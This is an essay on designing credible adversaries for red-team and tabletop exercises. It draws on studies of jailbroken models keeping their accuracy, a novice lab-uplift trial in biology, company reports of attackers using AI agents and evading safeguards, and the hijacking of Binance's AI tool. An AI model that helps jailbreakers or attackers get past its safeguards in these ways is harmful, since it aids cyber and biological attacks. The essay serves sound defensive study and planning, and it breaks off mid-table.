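Checking whether a jailbroken model gives good instructions for a weapon would normally require an expert to judge them or someone to build the weapon. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided this problem by training models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, in subjects such as mathematics and biology. They then used eight jailbreaks to get the models to answer. All eight got past the refusals in mathematics, but accuracy fell by as much as 92 percent. Nikolić and colleagues call this loss the jailbreak tax.

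Stronger models now lose less accuracy when jailbroken. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) covers 28 jailbreaks, five sets of biology questions and five Claude models, from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6. More capable models lost less accuracy, and Opus 4.6 lost very little under nearly all the jailbreaks when it had the most time to think. Losses were larger on tasks that needed a lot of reasoning and in a preliminary test where the model worked as an agent.

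It is no longer safe to assume that most jailbroken answers from the best models are poor, as a sceptic reasonably could in 2024. However, most of the 28 jailbreaks can't get past the classifiers now in use, which are separate programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs. The tests also used harmless biology questions, and dangerous ones might give different results.

An accurate answer may add little to what an attacker could find elsewhere. Suppose a red team asks 100 forbidden questions and gets 90 answers, of which 60 are accurate. If a search engine would have supplied 50 of those 60, the attacker needed the model for only 10. The red team can truthfully report a 90 percent success rate, but a reader who takes this as a measure of help to attackers will overestimate that help ninefold. The 10 answers could still matter a great deal if one solves the problem that was holding the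 attacker up.

### Planning a biological attack on paper

Uplift studies measure this extra help directly, by comparing people who have a model with people who don't. An early one, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), had teams of experts play malicious groups and plan a biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had a language model. According to AI CERTs, a certification company, each team had three people and up to 80 hours, and judges scored the plans for feasibility on a nine-point scale.

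RAND concluded in its study that the models available at the time didn't measurably change the risk. Those models date from 2023, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

The method is still worth copying because it compared teams that had a model with teams that didn't. The people playing terrorists may well have been bolder or more skilled than real ones, but that would have been true of both groups, so it should have affected the comparison much less than it affected the plans themselves.

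Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned against treating the findings as conclusive. Only 15 teams took part, so one unusually good team could noticeably change its group's average. A written plan also doesn't show whether the team could do the laboratory work.

### Novices in a laboratory

By early 2025, models scored very well on written biology tests. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a post for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models.

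Models also helped beginners with this kind of test. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports on 57 novices who did biology tasks on a computer with models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. The gains were large, about fourfold in one comparison. On some tests, novices with a model did better than experts had.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) then tested whether such gains carry over to a laboratory. The 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, had almost no laboratory experience. 77 were randomly assigned to use models as well as the internet, while the other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, everyone worked alone in a laboratory on tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus. The models were the best available from Anthropic,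 Google DeepMind and OpenAI at the time, with their safety classifiers switched off.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Biology experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) predicted the numbers before seeing the results. The research team had made its own assumptions when deciding how many people to recruit.

| | Completed with internet only | Completed with models too | Ratio |
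|---|---|---|---|
| Research team's assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.15 |
| Experts' and superforecasters' prediction | 12.0% | 27.0% | 2.25 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

The experts and superforecasters overestimated what beginners could do in a laboratory, especially beginners who had AI. They expected about 21 of the 77 people with models to finish, but only 4 did, a gap too large to attribute to chance. In the group without models, they expected 9 to finish, and 5 did.

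The trial is much less informative about how much AI multiplies a novice's chances. So few people finished that the 95 percent confidence interval for that multiple runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes the predicted 2.25. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial with so few successes had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

Other measures suggest that the models helped somewhat. Of the people with models, 69 percent succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55 percent of the others. People with models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the team tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They did this analysis after the low completion rates became clear, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

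Between the second and eighth weeks, participants without models became more convinced that models would have helped them, while participants with models became less convinced that the models had helped. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource. Like the players in most exercises, the participants without models were only imagining AI help, and they thought more highly of it than the participants who had it.

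Hong and colleagues note that their trial might make the task look easier than it would be for a real attacker, because they supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some steps and didn't require anyone to combine the tasks into one project. They note that it might also make the task look harder, because participants had only four hours of training in using models, and 40 percent of those with access to models never uploaded a picture. We can also learn little from the trial about trained biologists, who can spot a model's mistakes and ask better questions.

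Even if AI greatly improves laboratory skills, it might raise the risk of an attack by less. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters expected the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak to be about twice as high if a future trial found a fivefold improvement. Their estimates of biological risk also converged after they saw a completed trial's results and one another's predictions, which suggests that they had disagreed partly because they lacked data.

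The models in the trial are more than a year old. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that its 2025 models clearly could not give skilled users meaningful help with dangerous biological research, but that it can no longer give that assurance about its newer models. The 5.2 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to what novices could do with a model from late 2026.

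### What attackers have done with AI

AI companies investigate and ban customers who use their models for attacks, and their reports are the closest thing to a record of how real attackers use AI. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) classifies the activity of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. Most attackers used AI to prepare for attacks. Sixty-nine percent used it to develop tools, mostly malicious software, but only 6.5 percent used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network.

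Guru and colleagues rated 33 percent of accounts as medium risk or higher in the first half of the year and 56 percent in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. Their risk score adds up the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible impact, so someone with working malware and no known victims can score fairly high. They warn that the score measures how worrying a case is and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

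By September 2026, attackers had gone further. In most of the cyber operations that Anthropic described that month, AI carried out or coordinated much of the attack, while people chose the targets and looked through the stolen data. Anthropic chose these cases because they were the most notable and novel it had found, so they don't show what a typical attacker does.

Some of these cases look a lot like the invented extortion gang. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and threatens to publish it, broke into a software company and used that access to take about 200 of its customers' data. They also collected login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. An umpire who hadn't seen this case might have ruled that no gang could manage so many victims at once.

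The details still differ from the fourfold blackout. The gang reached its victims through one shared supplier, which took much less coordination than four separate break-ins, and it wanted data it could sell or use for extortion. At one energy company, the attackers said they could remotely control the current in customers' electric-car chargers. Anthropic reports this only as a claim, and extortionists have a reason to exaggerate. One attacker claimed to have collected bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the companies they were extorting, so the same person may sometimes collect rewards as both a tester and a criminal.

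Documented attackers also fail in ways that adversaries in exercises seldom do. A group in Yemen used several copies of Claude as a small engineering team to write guidance software for rockets. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong.

Anthropic's five biological cases involve working scientists, several of them on state-supported projects, who got around the company's regional restrictions to do research with both peaceful and harmful uses. These scientists don't resemble the terrorists in Dark Winter or Atlantic Storm. In one case the safeguards confined a researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, which provided mostly clerical help. The company doesn't accuse any of the scientists of intending harm or regard the cases as signs of an imminent attack.

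AI has changed influence campaigns less than it has changed cyberattacks. In October 2026 OpenAI banned ChatGPT accounts behind one Russian and one Iranian campaign. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) quotes the company's conclusion that the campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier. The Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America, whose local employees apparently didn't know whom they were working for. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles, but their social media comments attracted little attention.

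A Russian influence operation used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to its superiors, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). ChatGPT also helped it forge leaked documents, and some of its false stories spread widely enough to provoke official denials. The same article says that OpenAI gave the operation the highest impact rating of any it had disrupted. An exercise designer who saw only that rating, and not how the operation used ChatGPT, might give Red an AI that writes irresistible propaganda.

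### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. Within days, Sinkewicz (2026), in *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft*, reported one expert's view that the theft signalled a wave of AI attacks, and Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, expected AI to "turbocharge" such crimes soon.

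Binance published its first findings on the hack on 3 November. The hackers had started in June and got into engineers' computers with a fake job interview and software hidden in an advertisement. On 20 October they used one of Binance's own AI tools to help them reach two more engineers' computers. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the security executive Ori Segal argues that only the use of the AI tool was new, and says of the other steps that "None of it required a model".

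Segal runs a security company and was commenting on someone else's investigation. The attackers may also have used a model even if they didn't need one, for example to write the fake recruiter's messages. And the early commentators were mostly talking about future attacks, so this one can't prove them right or wrong. Still, if Segal is right, the theft is weak evidence for a new kind of AI attacker and much better evidence that patient criminals can do enormous damage with familiar methods. It also suggests hijacking the victim's AI, a move that a Red player fixated on the attacker's AI might overlook.

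### What the records leave out

Companies can report only the attackers they catch, and they probably catch careless ones more often. Suppose 900 careless and 100 careful attackers use a model, and its developer detects half of the careless ones but only a tenth of the careful ones. Its records will contain 450 careless attackers and 10 careful ones, so careful attackers will seem to make up about 2 percent of the total instead of 10 percent. Published case studies are biased in the opposite direction, because companies choose the most striking ones.

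Each company also sees only part of what an attacker does. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence operation, exposed by Anthropic, that was run by an actor OpenAI had already banned under another name. One of the weapons developers in Anthropic's report ran a separate model on an internal network, where no AI company could monitor it.

A company may also see an attacker's requests without learning what came of them. In one case, OpenAI gave the public side of an influence operation a low rating because it seemed to have reached few real people. OpenAI had too little evidence to assess the covert side.

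Records also lag behind the technology. The data on the 832 accounts ends in March 2026, and Anthropic's September report includes no misuse of its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, except for one case of copying a model's abilities. The company's safeguards may be part of the reason. But an attacker with an equally capable model that lacks those safeguards could do things not yet recorded, so a designer can't treat the worst recorded case as an upper limit.

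### When testing is too weak

A red team can also make attackers look weaker than they are by making too few attempts. Suppose an attack works 1 percent of the time. A tester who tries it 50 times has about a 40 percent chance of seeing it work (1 − 0.99⁵⁰), while an attacker who tries it 500 times is almost certain to succeed. This advantage shrinks if the developer notices repeated failures and bans the account, but an attacker who can keep opening new accounts may regain most of it. The platform operator in one of Anthropic's biological cases was using Claude again within days of a ban.

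Attackers can also take longer to prepare than testers can. The people who robbed Binance worked on the theft for about four months, which is more time than a company is likely to give testers just before a release.

Weak testing can be hard to recognise because it produces the same result as a strong defence. When Souly and colleagues first looked at their 17 jailbreaks, few worked on the three ordinary models they had chosen. This could have meant that the models were safe or that the jailbreaks were poor. They added a fourth model, whose makers had removed its safety training, to check that their graders could recognise a harmful answer. A red team that finds nothing could similarly show that its methods work on a system with known flaws.

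The jailbreak tax may look larger than it is for the same reason. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* lists adapting jailbreaks to AI agents as future work, so agents may have lost some accuracy in its preliminary test because the attacks were designed for a different setting. The paper also notes that the strongest attackers can already get past deployed safeguards with hardly any loss of accuracy. It advises companies not to assume that a jailbroken model will be less useful to an attacker unless they have tested that combination of model, jailbreak and task.

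## When is it right to play a stronger adversary than the evidence supports?

An umpire who allows only attacks that have already happened can make an adversary look weak, and so can a tester who gives up after 50 attempts. Some sponsors therefore want a Red stronger than anything on record. The arguments for this are mostly inferences about how losses and learning work. No published experiment seems to have run the same exercise with a realistic Red and an exaggerated one and compared what the defenders learned.

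### The case for exaggeration

Rare attacks can cause most of the harm. *Evaluating counterterrorism spending* puts the loss from a shooting like the one at the Fort Hood army base at $100 million and the loss from the September 11 attacks at $200 billion. If one attack in 100 were of the larger kind and the rest were of the smaller kind, the large attack would account for 95 percent of the losses. But a sponsor who ran ten exercises and picked attacks at their real frequency would have only about a 10 percent chance of playing it. This is a good reason to play a rare attack more often than it occurs, but it doesn't justify giving the attackers abilities that nobody has.

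Defenders also learn more when their plan fails. If the national crisis committee loses one grid operator and restores the power by lunchtime, it learns only that its plan can handle losing one. The repair crews may not run out until it loses a second and a third. An article in War on the Rocks warns that planners tend to credit their favourite plans with benefits they have never tested. A director can find the breaking point by strengthening Red in steps, and has little reason to go far beyond it, because a committee that loses the whole grid to Red's first move learns almost nothing about its repair crews.

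Real adversaries respond to defences, so a Red confined to past attacks will make current defences look better than they are. Mueller, in *Assessing Measures Designed to Protect the Homeland*, points out that a terrorist can turn from a protected target to an unprotected one of similar importance. If the ministry protects the four largest grid operators, Red should be free to attack the fifth. This makes Red more flexible without giving it more skill, money or staff.

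The evidence on AI is also often out of date. For example, the laboratory trial of novices used models from mid-2025, while designers may set an exercise a year or more in the future. An adversary that exactly matches the published evidence may be too weak for such an exercise.

### Intelligence Rising's pace of progress

Intelligence Rising is the best example of an exaggeration that turned out well. Its designers built the first official version in 2019 around a technology tree, a chart showing which advances in AI depend on which others. They hoped the tree would be a fairly accurate guide to the following decades, but they deliberately made progress in the game faster than their own median estimates. They wanted to convince players that AI might advance faster than the players had expected, not that the game's pace was right. The faster pace was also practical, because very advanced AI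 would arrive while world politics still looked familiar to the players.

By 2024, Gruetzemacher and colleagues had found that the faster pace was "surprisingly more accurate". In a 2022 forecasting tournament, experts' and professional forecasters' predictions of AI benchmark scores and computing power for 2024 and 2025 were all too low, which was the error the designers were guarding against. An exercise based on these forecasts would have given its players an AI that improved too slowly.

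The designers were judging their own game, though, and they don't compare its timetable with real events step by step. They acknowledge that it missed some important developments. It focused on big firms such as Alphabet and Microsoft, while small startups were producing much of the most innovative AI. It included a boom in AI products but didn't anticipate ChatGPT.

The designers' choice about the pace of AI progress looks reasonable in hindsight because forecasters had been too cautious. But getting the pace right doesn't show that the rest of the game is accurate, such as how often thefts succeed or how readily teams go to war. Anyone who wanted to exaggerate the success of spies would need separate evidence that people usually underestimate it.

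The players also could not have known that the pace would prove accurate. They would have left a game just as impressed by its fast pace if AI progress had stalled a month later.

### Is the defence worth buying?

After an exercise, a sponsor may want to buy a defence against the attack that Red carried out. Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, apply a standard rule to such decisions. A defence is worth buying when

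probability × loss × share of loss prevented > cost

The probability is the chance that an attack would succeed in a given year without the defence, and the cost is also per year.

Suppose a blackout at four grid operators would cost the country $10 billion. Backup controls would prevent 20 percent of that loss and cost $50 million a year. If the chance of the blackout is 5 percent a year, the controls save an average of $100 million a year (0.05 × $10 billion × 0.2), so the ministry should buy them. If the chance is 0.5 percent, they save only $10 million a year and aren't worth the money. The break-even probability is 2.5 percent a year ($50 million ÷ ($10 billion × 0.2)).

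A severe exercise can help check the estimate that the backup controls would prevent 20 percent of the loss. Suppose engineers try the real controls during the exercise and find that most of them don't work when all four operators are down. The ministry may then lower the estimate to 5 percent, which makes the controls much harder to justify.

| Share of the loss that the controls prevent | Yearly probability above which they are worth buying |
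|---|---|
| 40% | 1.25% |
| 20% | 2.5% |
| 5% | 10% |

For this purpose, it doesn't matter whether Red could really have caused the blackout. But the exercise can't show whether the probability of a blackout is 5 percent or 0.5 percent, because its designers chose to include the blackout.

The ministry has to get the probability from somewhere else. Mueller and Stewart derive one from insurance prices. In 2009 the median premium for terrorism cover on a $303 million property was $9,541 a year, which suggests that insurers put the chance of an attack below 1 in 30,000. This assumes that an attack would destroy the whole property, and government support for insurers may have kept premiums low. Insurers would also have much less evidence about a kind of attack that has never happened.

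The probability must also be for the specific scenario. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*, a 2018 briefing for Britain's new health secretary put the chance of a flu pandemic at 3 percent a year, based on three pandemics in the 20th century. It also gave a "reasonable worst case" of 750,000 deaths. The 3 percent covered any flu pandemic, and most would presumably be milder than the worst case, so multiplying the two numbers would exaggerate the expected deaths.

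A full calculation adds up the benefits from every attack that the defence would help with. Suppose the backup controls would also prevent 20 percent of the $1 billion loss from an attack on a single operator, and that such an attack has a 25 percent chance of succeeding each year. This adds $50 million to their annual benefit. Even if the chance of the fourfold blackout is only 0.5 percent, the controls save $60 million a year in total and are worth buying, mostly because of the single-operator attack.

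In 2021 the Royal Academy of Engineering advised the British government not to set priorities mainly by likelihood, because it is often hard to estimate with confidence. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry agreed, on the grounds that governments should also plan for unlikely events. This is good advice for choosing which scenarios to examine, but a ministry that can't afford every defence needs at least a rough idea of likelihood to decide which to fund. The break-even calculation makes this easier, because officials who disagree about whether the probability is 4 or 8 percent can still agree that it is above 2.5 percent.

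### What exaggeration can cost

Mueller and Stewart estimate that American governments spent $75 billion more on homeland security in 2009 than in 2001. They assume, generously in their view, that the increase prevented 45 percent of the losses from terrorism. To break even, it would have had to protect the country against 1,667 attacks a year, or more than four a day, that each did $100 million of damage. They argue that officials overspent partly because they focused on the worst case and neglected its probability.

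The Department of Homeland Security's scoring system made this neglect easier. According to a congressional analysis that Mueller and Stewart cite, the department often gave a target up to 80 points for its vulnerability and the consequences of an attack, and up to 20 for the likelihood of one, then added the two scores. A target that nobody would attack could still score 80 out of 100, whereas multiplying the scores would have given it zero.

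The calculation changes for the most extreme attack. If a nuclear explosion in New York would cost $5 trillion, the same spending would break even if it protected against one such attack every 30 years. Mueller and Stewart reply that anyone who thinks a nuclear attack is that likely should spend the money specifically on preventing nuclear terrorism. Someone who expects terrorists to become more capable would question their heavy reliance on the record of past attacks. Their evidence is also about worst-case planning in general, and doesn't show that any exercise caused the overspending.

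Money and attention spent on a spectacular threat aren't available for common ones. Mueller and Stewart report that by 2008, American spending on homeland security exceeded spending on all crime by $15 billion. They also suggest that the government might have reduced the damage from Hurricane Katrina if it had been less preoccupied with terrorism, but give no estimate of the effect.

A severe scenario can also lead people to treat the harm as inevitable. Britain's worst case for pandemic flu assumed that half the population would fall ill and did not account for any countermeasures. Planners focused on coping with illness and deaths and gave little thought to stopping the spread. Matt Hancock, the health secretary when Covid-19 arrived, called this a failure of doctrine. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, partly agreed but thought it sensible to plan for when everything else fails.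 Participants in the Robot Insurgency exercise may have risked similar fatalism, since many concluded that an effective response to the AI agents might be nearly impossible.

False alarms may make the public trust officials less. In 2004 the American attorney general, John Ashcroft, announced that al-Qaeda planned to attack the United States within months and had made 90 percent of the arrangements. The attack never came. People who hear several warnings like this might reasonably ignore the next one, but Mueller and Stewart don't measure whether that happened. They quote Michael Sheehan, a former New York counterterrorism official, who thought that people who exaggerate threats rarely have to answer for it.

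### The most likely and the most dangerous enemy

Military planners can prepare for a severe threat without treating it as a forecast because they usually describe at least two courses of action for the enemy. The most likely course is their best guess at what the enemy will do, and the most dangerous is the one that would do their own side the most harm if everything went right for the enemy. For the extortion gang, the most likely course might be to encrypt a company's billing records, and the most dangerous might be to black out several grid operators.

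The most dangerous course still has to be realistic. Armchair General, a military-history magazine, suggests discarding any course that the enemy lacks the resources or time for, or that its commander would consider too risky. The fourfold blackout might fail both tests. If so, the most dangerous course would be the worst attack the gang both could and would carry out, perhaps a blackout at one operator.

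Planners also need a way to tell which course the enemy has chosen. The U.S. Army's *ATP 2-01.3*, a manual on studying the enemy and the battlefield, tells analysts to work out where the possible courses would start to look different and which signs would confirm or rule out each. A break-in by the gang at one electricity company would fit either course. Break-ins at three more companies without a ransom demand would suggest that it was planning a blackout.

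This approach fails when planners prepare for only one of the courses. Rector, a US Army major, found that planners using the army's decision-making process often based plans on a single predicted course, either the most likely or the most dangerous, instead of on what the enemy was capable of. Brookings' *Rise of the futurists* (2020) warns that planners who use a single scenario are more likely to anchor on their first estimate of a risk and never re-evaluate it.

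Britain's pandemic planning failed in a similar way, although its 2019 risk assessment contained two scenarios, a flu pandemic that killed 820,000 people and a new infectious disease that killed only 200. Planners assumed that preparing for the flu scenario would prepare the country for any pandemic. They didn't plan for a new disease that spread as widely as flu, even though the SARS and MERS coronavirus outbreaks had made one foreseeable. The country had therefore prepared for an enormous number of deaths but had thought too little about large-scale testing, contact tracing and isolation.

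The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended replacing single worst cases with a wider range of scenarios. *JP 2-01.3*, an older manual from the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, similarly tells planners to identify the full set of enemy courses of action before ranking them. Papers published by RAND recommend looking at the best case as well as the worst, and keeping several models of an adversary so that planners have to acknowledge their uncertainty.

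Adding more scenarios won't help much if the one judged most likely is wrong. Scribner and Terhune argue in *EMLCOA 2.0* that the way the US Marine Corps teaches junior officers to work out an enemy's most likely course of action leaves them prone to mirror-imaging, or assuming the enemy thinks as they do.

Planning for more scenarios also takes more work. Katharine Hammond, who ran the British government's emergency-planning office before the pandemic, told the Inquiry that it didn't have the capacity to plan for many different pandemics. This is less of a problem for short exercises. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* reports that one of its centres has run hundreds of simulations of crises involving advanced AI, which is enough to play both likely and dangerous adversaries.

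## How can an exercise keep adversary moves credible?

Whether an exercise features a likely adversary or a dangerous one, someone has to keep Red's moves within what that adversary could and would do. An organiser could take eleven steps, four of them before play, three during it and four afterwards:

1. State what the exercise is for.
2. Write a profile of the adversary, with sources.
3. Recruit Red players who know that kind of adversary.
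4. Draw the adversary's uncertain goals by chance.
5. Make Red state each move's cost, chance of failure and evidence.
6. Use umpires who are independent of Red and the sponsor.
7. Record every override.
8. Label each move as observed, plausible or speculative.
9. Ask people who didn't play how likely the moves are.
10. Repeat the exercise with different Reds.
11. Score the predictions against later incidents.

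Nobody seems to have tested the whole procedure, and several steps are only reasonable proposals. The most practiced steps come from finance, where British regulators have had banks hire people to attack their systems since 2014.

### How banks choose realistic attackers

Under the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, a financial firm hires two independent companies. One studies who might attack the firm and writes "evidentially supported profiles" of those attackers. The other turns scenarios based on those profiles into attacks on the firm's live systems. Only a few people at the firm know about the test, and regulators oversee it from start to finish.

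This arrangement addresses the temptation to stage a spectacular attack, because the people who carry out the attack don't choose which attacker to imitate. The firm pays both companies, so it might prefer an easy test, but the regulators' oversight makes that harder to arrange.

The European Central Bank published a similar framework, TIBER-EU, in May 2018 (ECB guide for banks, 2025). In the current version, *TIBER-EU Framework* (ECB, 2025), scenarios are fictional but should follow real attackers' motives, aims and methods, and focus on "what is realistic rather than theoretically possible".

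EU law now requires financial institutions that authorities select to run such tests. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), the institution must choose at least three scenarios, and the attack phase must last at least 12 weeks. An outside company must supply the intelligence. If that company also supplies the attackers, it must keep the two groups of staff apart.

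Even so, a realistic test can make attackers look too weak. The ECB points out that real attackers may prepare for months and ignore the laws and ethical rules that bind testers. So when testers get stuck, the few insiders who know about the test can give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network. A tabletop exercise can do the same, provided its report distinguishes what Red achieved from what the umpires gave it.

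These tests find many weaknesses. Professional Security quotes a critic who counts 469 successful tactics across 13 CBEST tests, an average of 36 per test, but calls the tests "limited point in time assessments". American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* lists poorly configured systems among the problems, so evidently a simulated attacker doesn't have to be brilliant for a test to be useful. But these results don't show that the profiles predict who will attack, or that testers using an invented attacker would have found fewer weaknesses.

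The tests are also expensive enough that the ECB considers one every three years normal. They solve only part of the problem for a tabletop exercise, which has no live system to show whether an attack works and needs an umpire to decide.

### Before play

The sponsor and the designers should agree in writing on what the exercise is for and what it can't show. This makes it harder to pass off a stress test as a forecast later. Weuve and colleagues consider explicit objectives fundamental, and define an unhealthy game as one that doesn't meet its objectives. Their advice comes from experience, and there seems to be no experiment on whether a clear statement of purpose prevents misuse. Writing the statement takes an hour or two and may involve an awkward conversation, because some sponsors mainly want a game to win support for a policy they already favour.

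The adversary's profile should cover skill, money, time and tolerance of risk, to guard against players giving the adversary whatever its next move needs. For skill, money and time, designers can start from the five attacker categories in RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, which is about the theft of trained AI models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses the same definitions for the theft of AI research ideas.

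| Category | People | Time | Budget | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with limited expertise | Days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists |
| 2 | One capable professional | Weeks | Up to $10,000 | Many individual professional hackers |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals | Months | Up to $1 million | Well-known criminal groups |
| 4 | 100 people with varied expertise | A year | Up to $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups |
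| 5 | 1,000 people, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The top priorities of the most capable states |

The third category also includes insiders, who have less money and expertise than a criminal group but much better access. The extortion gang that blacked out four grid operators would probably belong here too. In that case, its players would have had at most ten people to divide among four break-ins.

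The categories are based on the number of people in a group, which is becoming a less reliable measure of what the group can do. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, for example, had AI agents collect login tokens for them. A designer who gives ten criminals a capable model must therefore decide how many extra people the model is equivalent to, and say where that number came from.

The categories also reveal little about what an attacker wants. A UK Ministry of Defence handbook recommends force field analysis for working this out. The red cell writes down the adversary's likely attitude to an action, then lists what encourages and discourages that action under the headings conditions, beliefs, motives and values. For a gang considering a blackout, the hope of a large ransom would be listed as encouraging the attack and fear of the security services as discouraging it. The method makes a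 missing motive hard to overlook, but the handbook contains no evidence that it improves predictions.

Gathering intelligence typically takes about four weeks in the EU's bank tests, but a few days might be enough for a half-day tabletop exercise. Analysts' forecasts can be badly wrong, as those of Soviet missiles were, so the adversary profile should give a source for each entry and mark the guesses. Profiles of states need extra caution because many of the national-security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A profile that relies only on public attacks will therefore make states look too weak.

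Red players who know the adversary are less likely to assume that it thinks as they do. The UK Ministry of Defence recommends a small red cell whose members have no other job in the exercise, know the adversary well and know nothing secret about Blue's plans. It suggests putting them in a separate location if necessary. Detectives or people who negotiate with extortionists might be suitable players for a criminal gang.

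RAND's social scientists used specialists and got a restrained Soviet team, which suggests that specialists help, but their game differed from the more violent ones in many other ways. Specialists are also scarce. They may have fixed ideas, so two or three who disagree with one another are probably better than one whom nobody can contradict.

Even specialists may not know what a particular adversary wants. If Red chooses the goal, it can choose the one that makes the best story. The AI Futures Project avoids this by setting its AI's goals at random, and other exercises could do the same. Designers might give a gang an 80 percent chance of wanting a ransom, 15 percent of wanting data to sell and 5 percent of wanting publicity. The draw takes almost no effort, but it is only as accurate as the percentages. Ten exercises in a row would also have a 60 percent chance (0.95¹⁰) of never featuring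 the gang that wants publicity, so designers who need to study that gang should choose it deliberately and say so.

### During play

Before the umpires consider a move, Red should write down the people, time and money it would take, how likely it is to fail, and what evidence supports that estimate. The umpires can correct the numbers and then roll dice to decide the outcome. This makes Red account for the resources that coordination takes and think about failure, which scenarios tend to neglect.

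The restrained RAND games also had written moves and referees who could reject them, which is weak evidence that these rules help. The main drawback is time. If Red makes six moves and each takes five minutes to write up, the exercise loses half an hour, unless Red writes while Blue deliberates. Players may also learn to write persuasive justifications for moves they chose because they were exciting. Umpires should therefore ask for a source, including for any claim that "an AI could do this".

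Umpires should be independent of both Red and the exercise's sponsor. Red players who judge their own moves may start playing to win. In Millennium Challenge 2002, controllers from the command running the exercise constrained Red until its defeat was scripted. To avoid a similar conflict of interest, the EU's rules for banks strongly encourage authorities not to let the officials who manage a bank's test supervise that bank during the test. Outside umpires cost money and may know less about the organisation than insiders. An insider could advise them without having a vote. Independent umpiring is common sense and established practice in bank testing, but its effect on the realism of exercises hasn't been measured.

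Umpires sometimes have good reasons to override the dice or the rules. They may revive a side so that its players have something to do, or let an attack succeed so that Blue can practise the response. Each time, somebody should write down what would have happened, what the umpires did instead and why. Otherwise, a reader may mistake a decision made for the sake of the exercise for a finding about the adversary.

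Other fields already require this kind of record. The EU's rules make testers get approval for any change to an agreed plan. American intelligence rules, revised in 2015, require analysts to present credible alternatives and document why they set them aside. Gerber wants military planners to do the same with warnings from red teams. In an exercise, one person taking notes can keep the record, though the sponsor may not like what it shows.

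### After play

Readers of a report can't judge Red's moves unless they know how much evidence there is for each. Three labels would cover most cases:

- Observed: a comparable attacker has done this to a comparable target.
- Plausible: the parts of the move have happened or worked in tests, but not in this combination or by this kind of attacker.
- Speculative: at least one essential part has no evidence behind it.

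The UK Ministry of Defence similarly has planners label their assumptions as supported, caveated or unsupported. Labelling a dozen moves might take an afternoon, much of it spent arguing about borderline cases. The labels need a date and can't replace probabilities, because an observed move can still be very rare and a speculative one may happen next month.

Players shouldn't supply those probabilities, because they have just spent hours imagining the attack. Organisers should instead ask specialists who didn't take part, giving them the adversary's profile and a plain description of each move without telling them what happened in the game. It may help to ask how many of 100 such gangs would try the move, and how many of those would succeed, since people tend to make fewer mistakes with frequencies.

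RAND did something similar for the theft of AI models. It interviewed 32 experts, who helped rate how feasible each of 38 methods would be for each of five categories of attacker. The experts could comment on draft scores, and some debated them at workshops. RAND disregarded ratings that conflicted with known attacks. The experts agreed much more on the ratings for amateurs and criminals than on those for states.

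Outsiders can be wrong too, as the experts and superforecasters were about the laboratory trial of novices, so a report should include the full range of estimates. Collecting them would take a few hours of several specialists' time, which is little compared with what would be wasted preparing for the wrong attack.

Repeating the exercise with different Red teams shows how much of the result depended on one person's imagination. If four out of five Red teams demand a ransom and the fifth causes a blackout, the blackout is better evidence about the fifth team than about gangs. Repetition is probably the most expensive step. A cheaper version would give several small teams the same profile and opening situation and ask only for their first moves. But this would remove the interaction with an opponent, which seems to be what made role-players good forecasters in Green and Armstrong's experiments.

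The last step is to check the forecasts against what happened. Otherwise, Red players and outside specialists can't learn whether they exaggerate. One common method is to square the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score means a more accurate forecast.

| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it doesn't |
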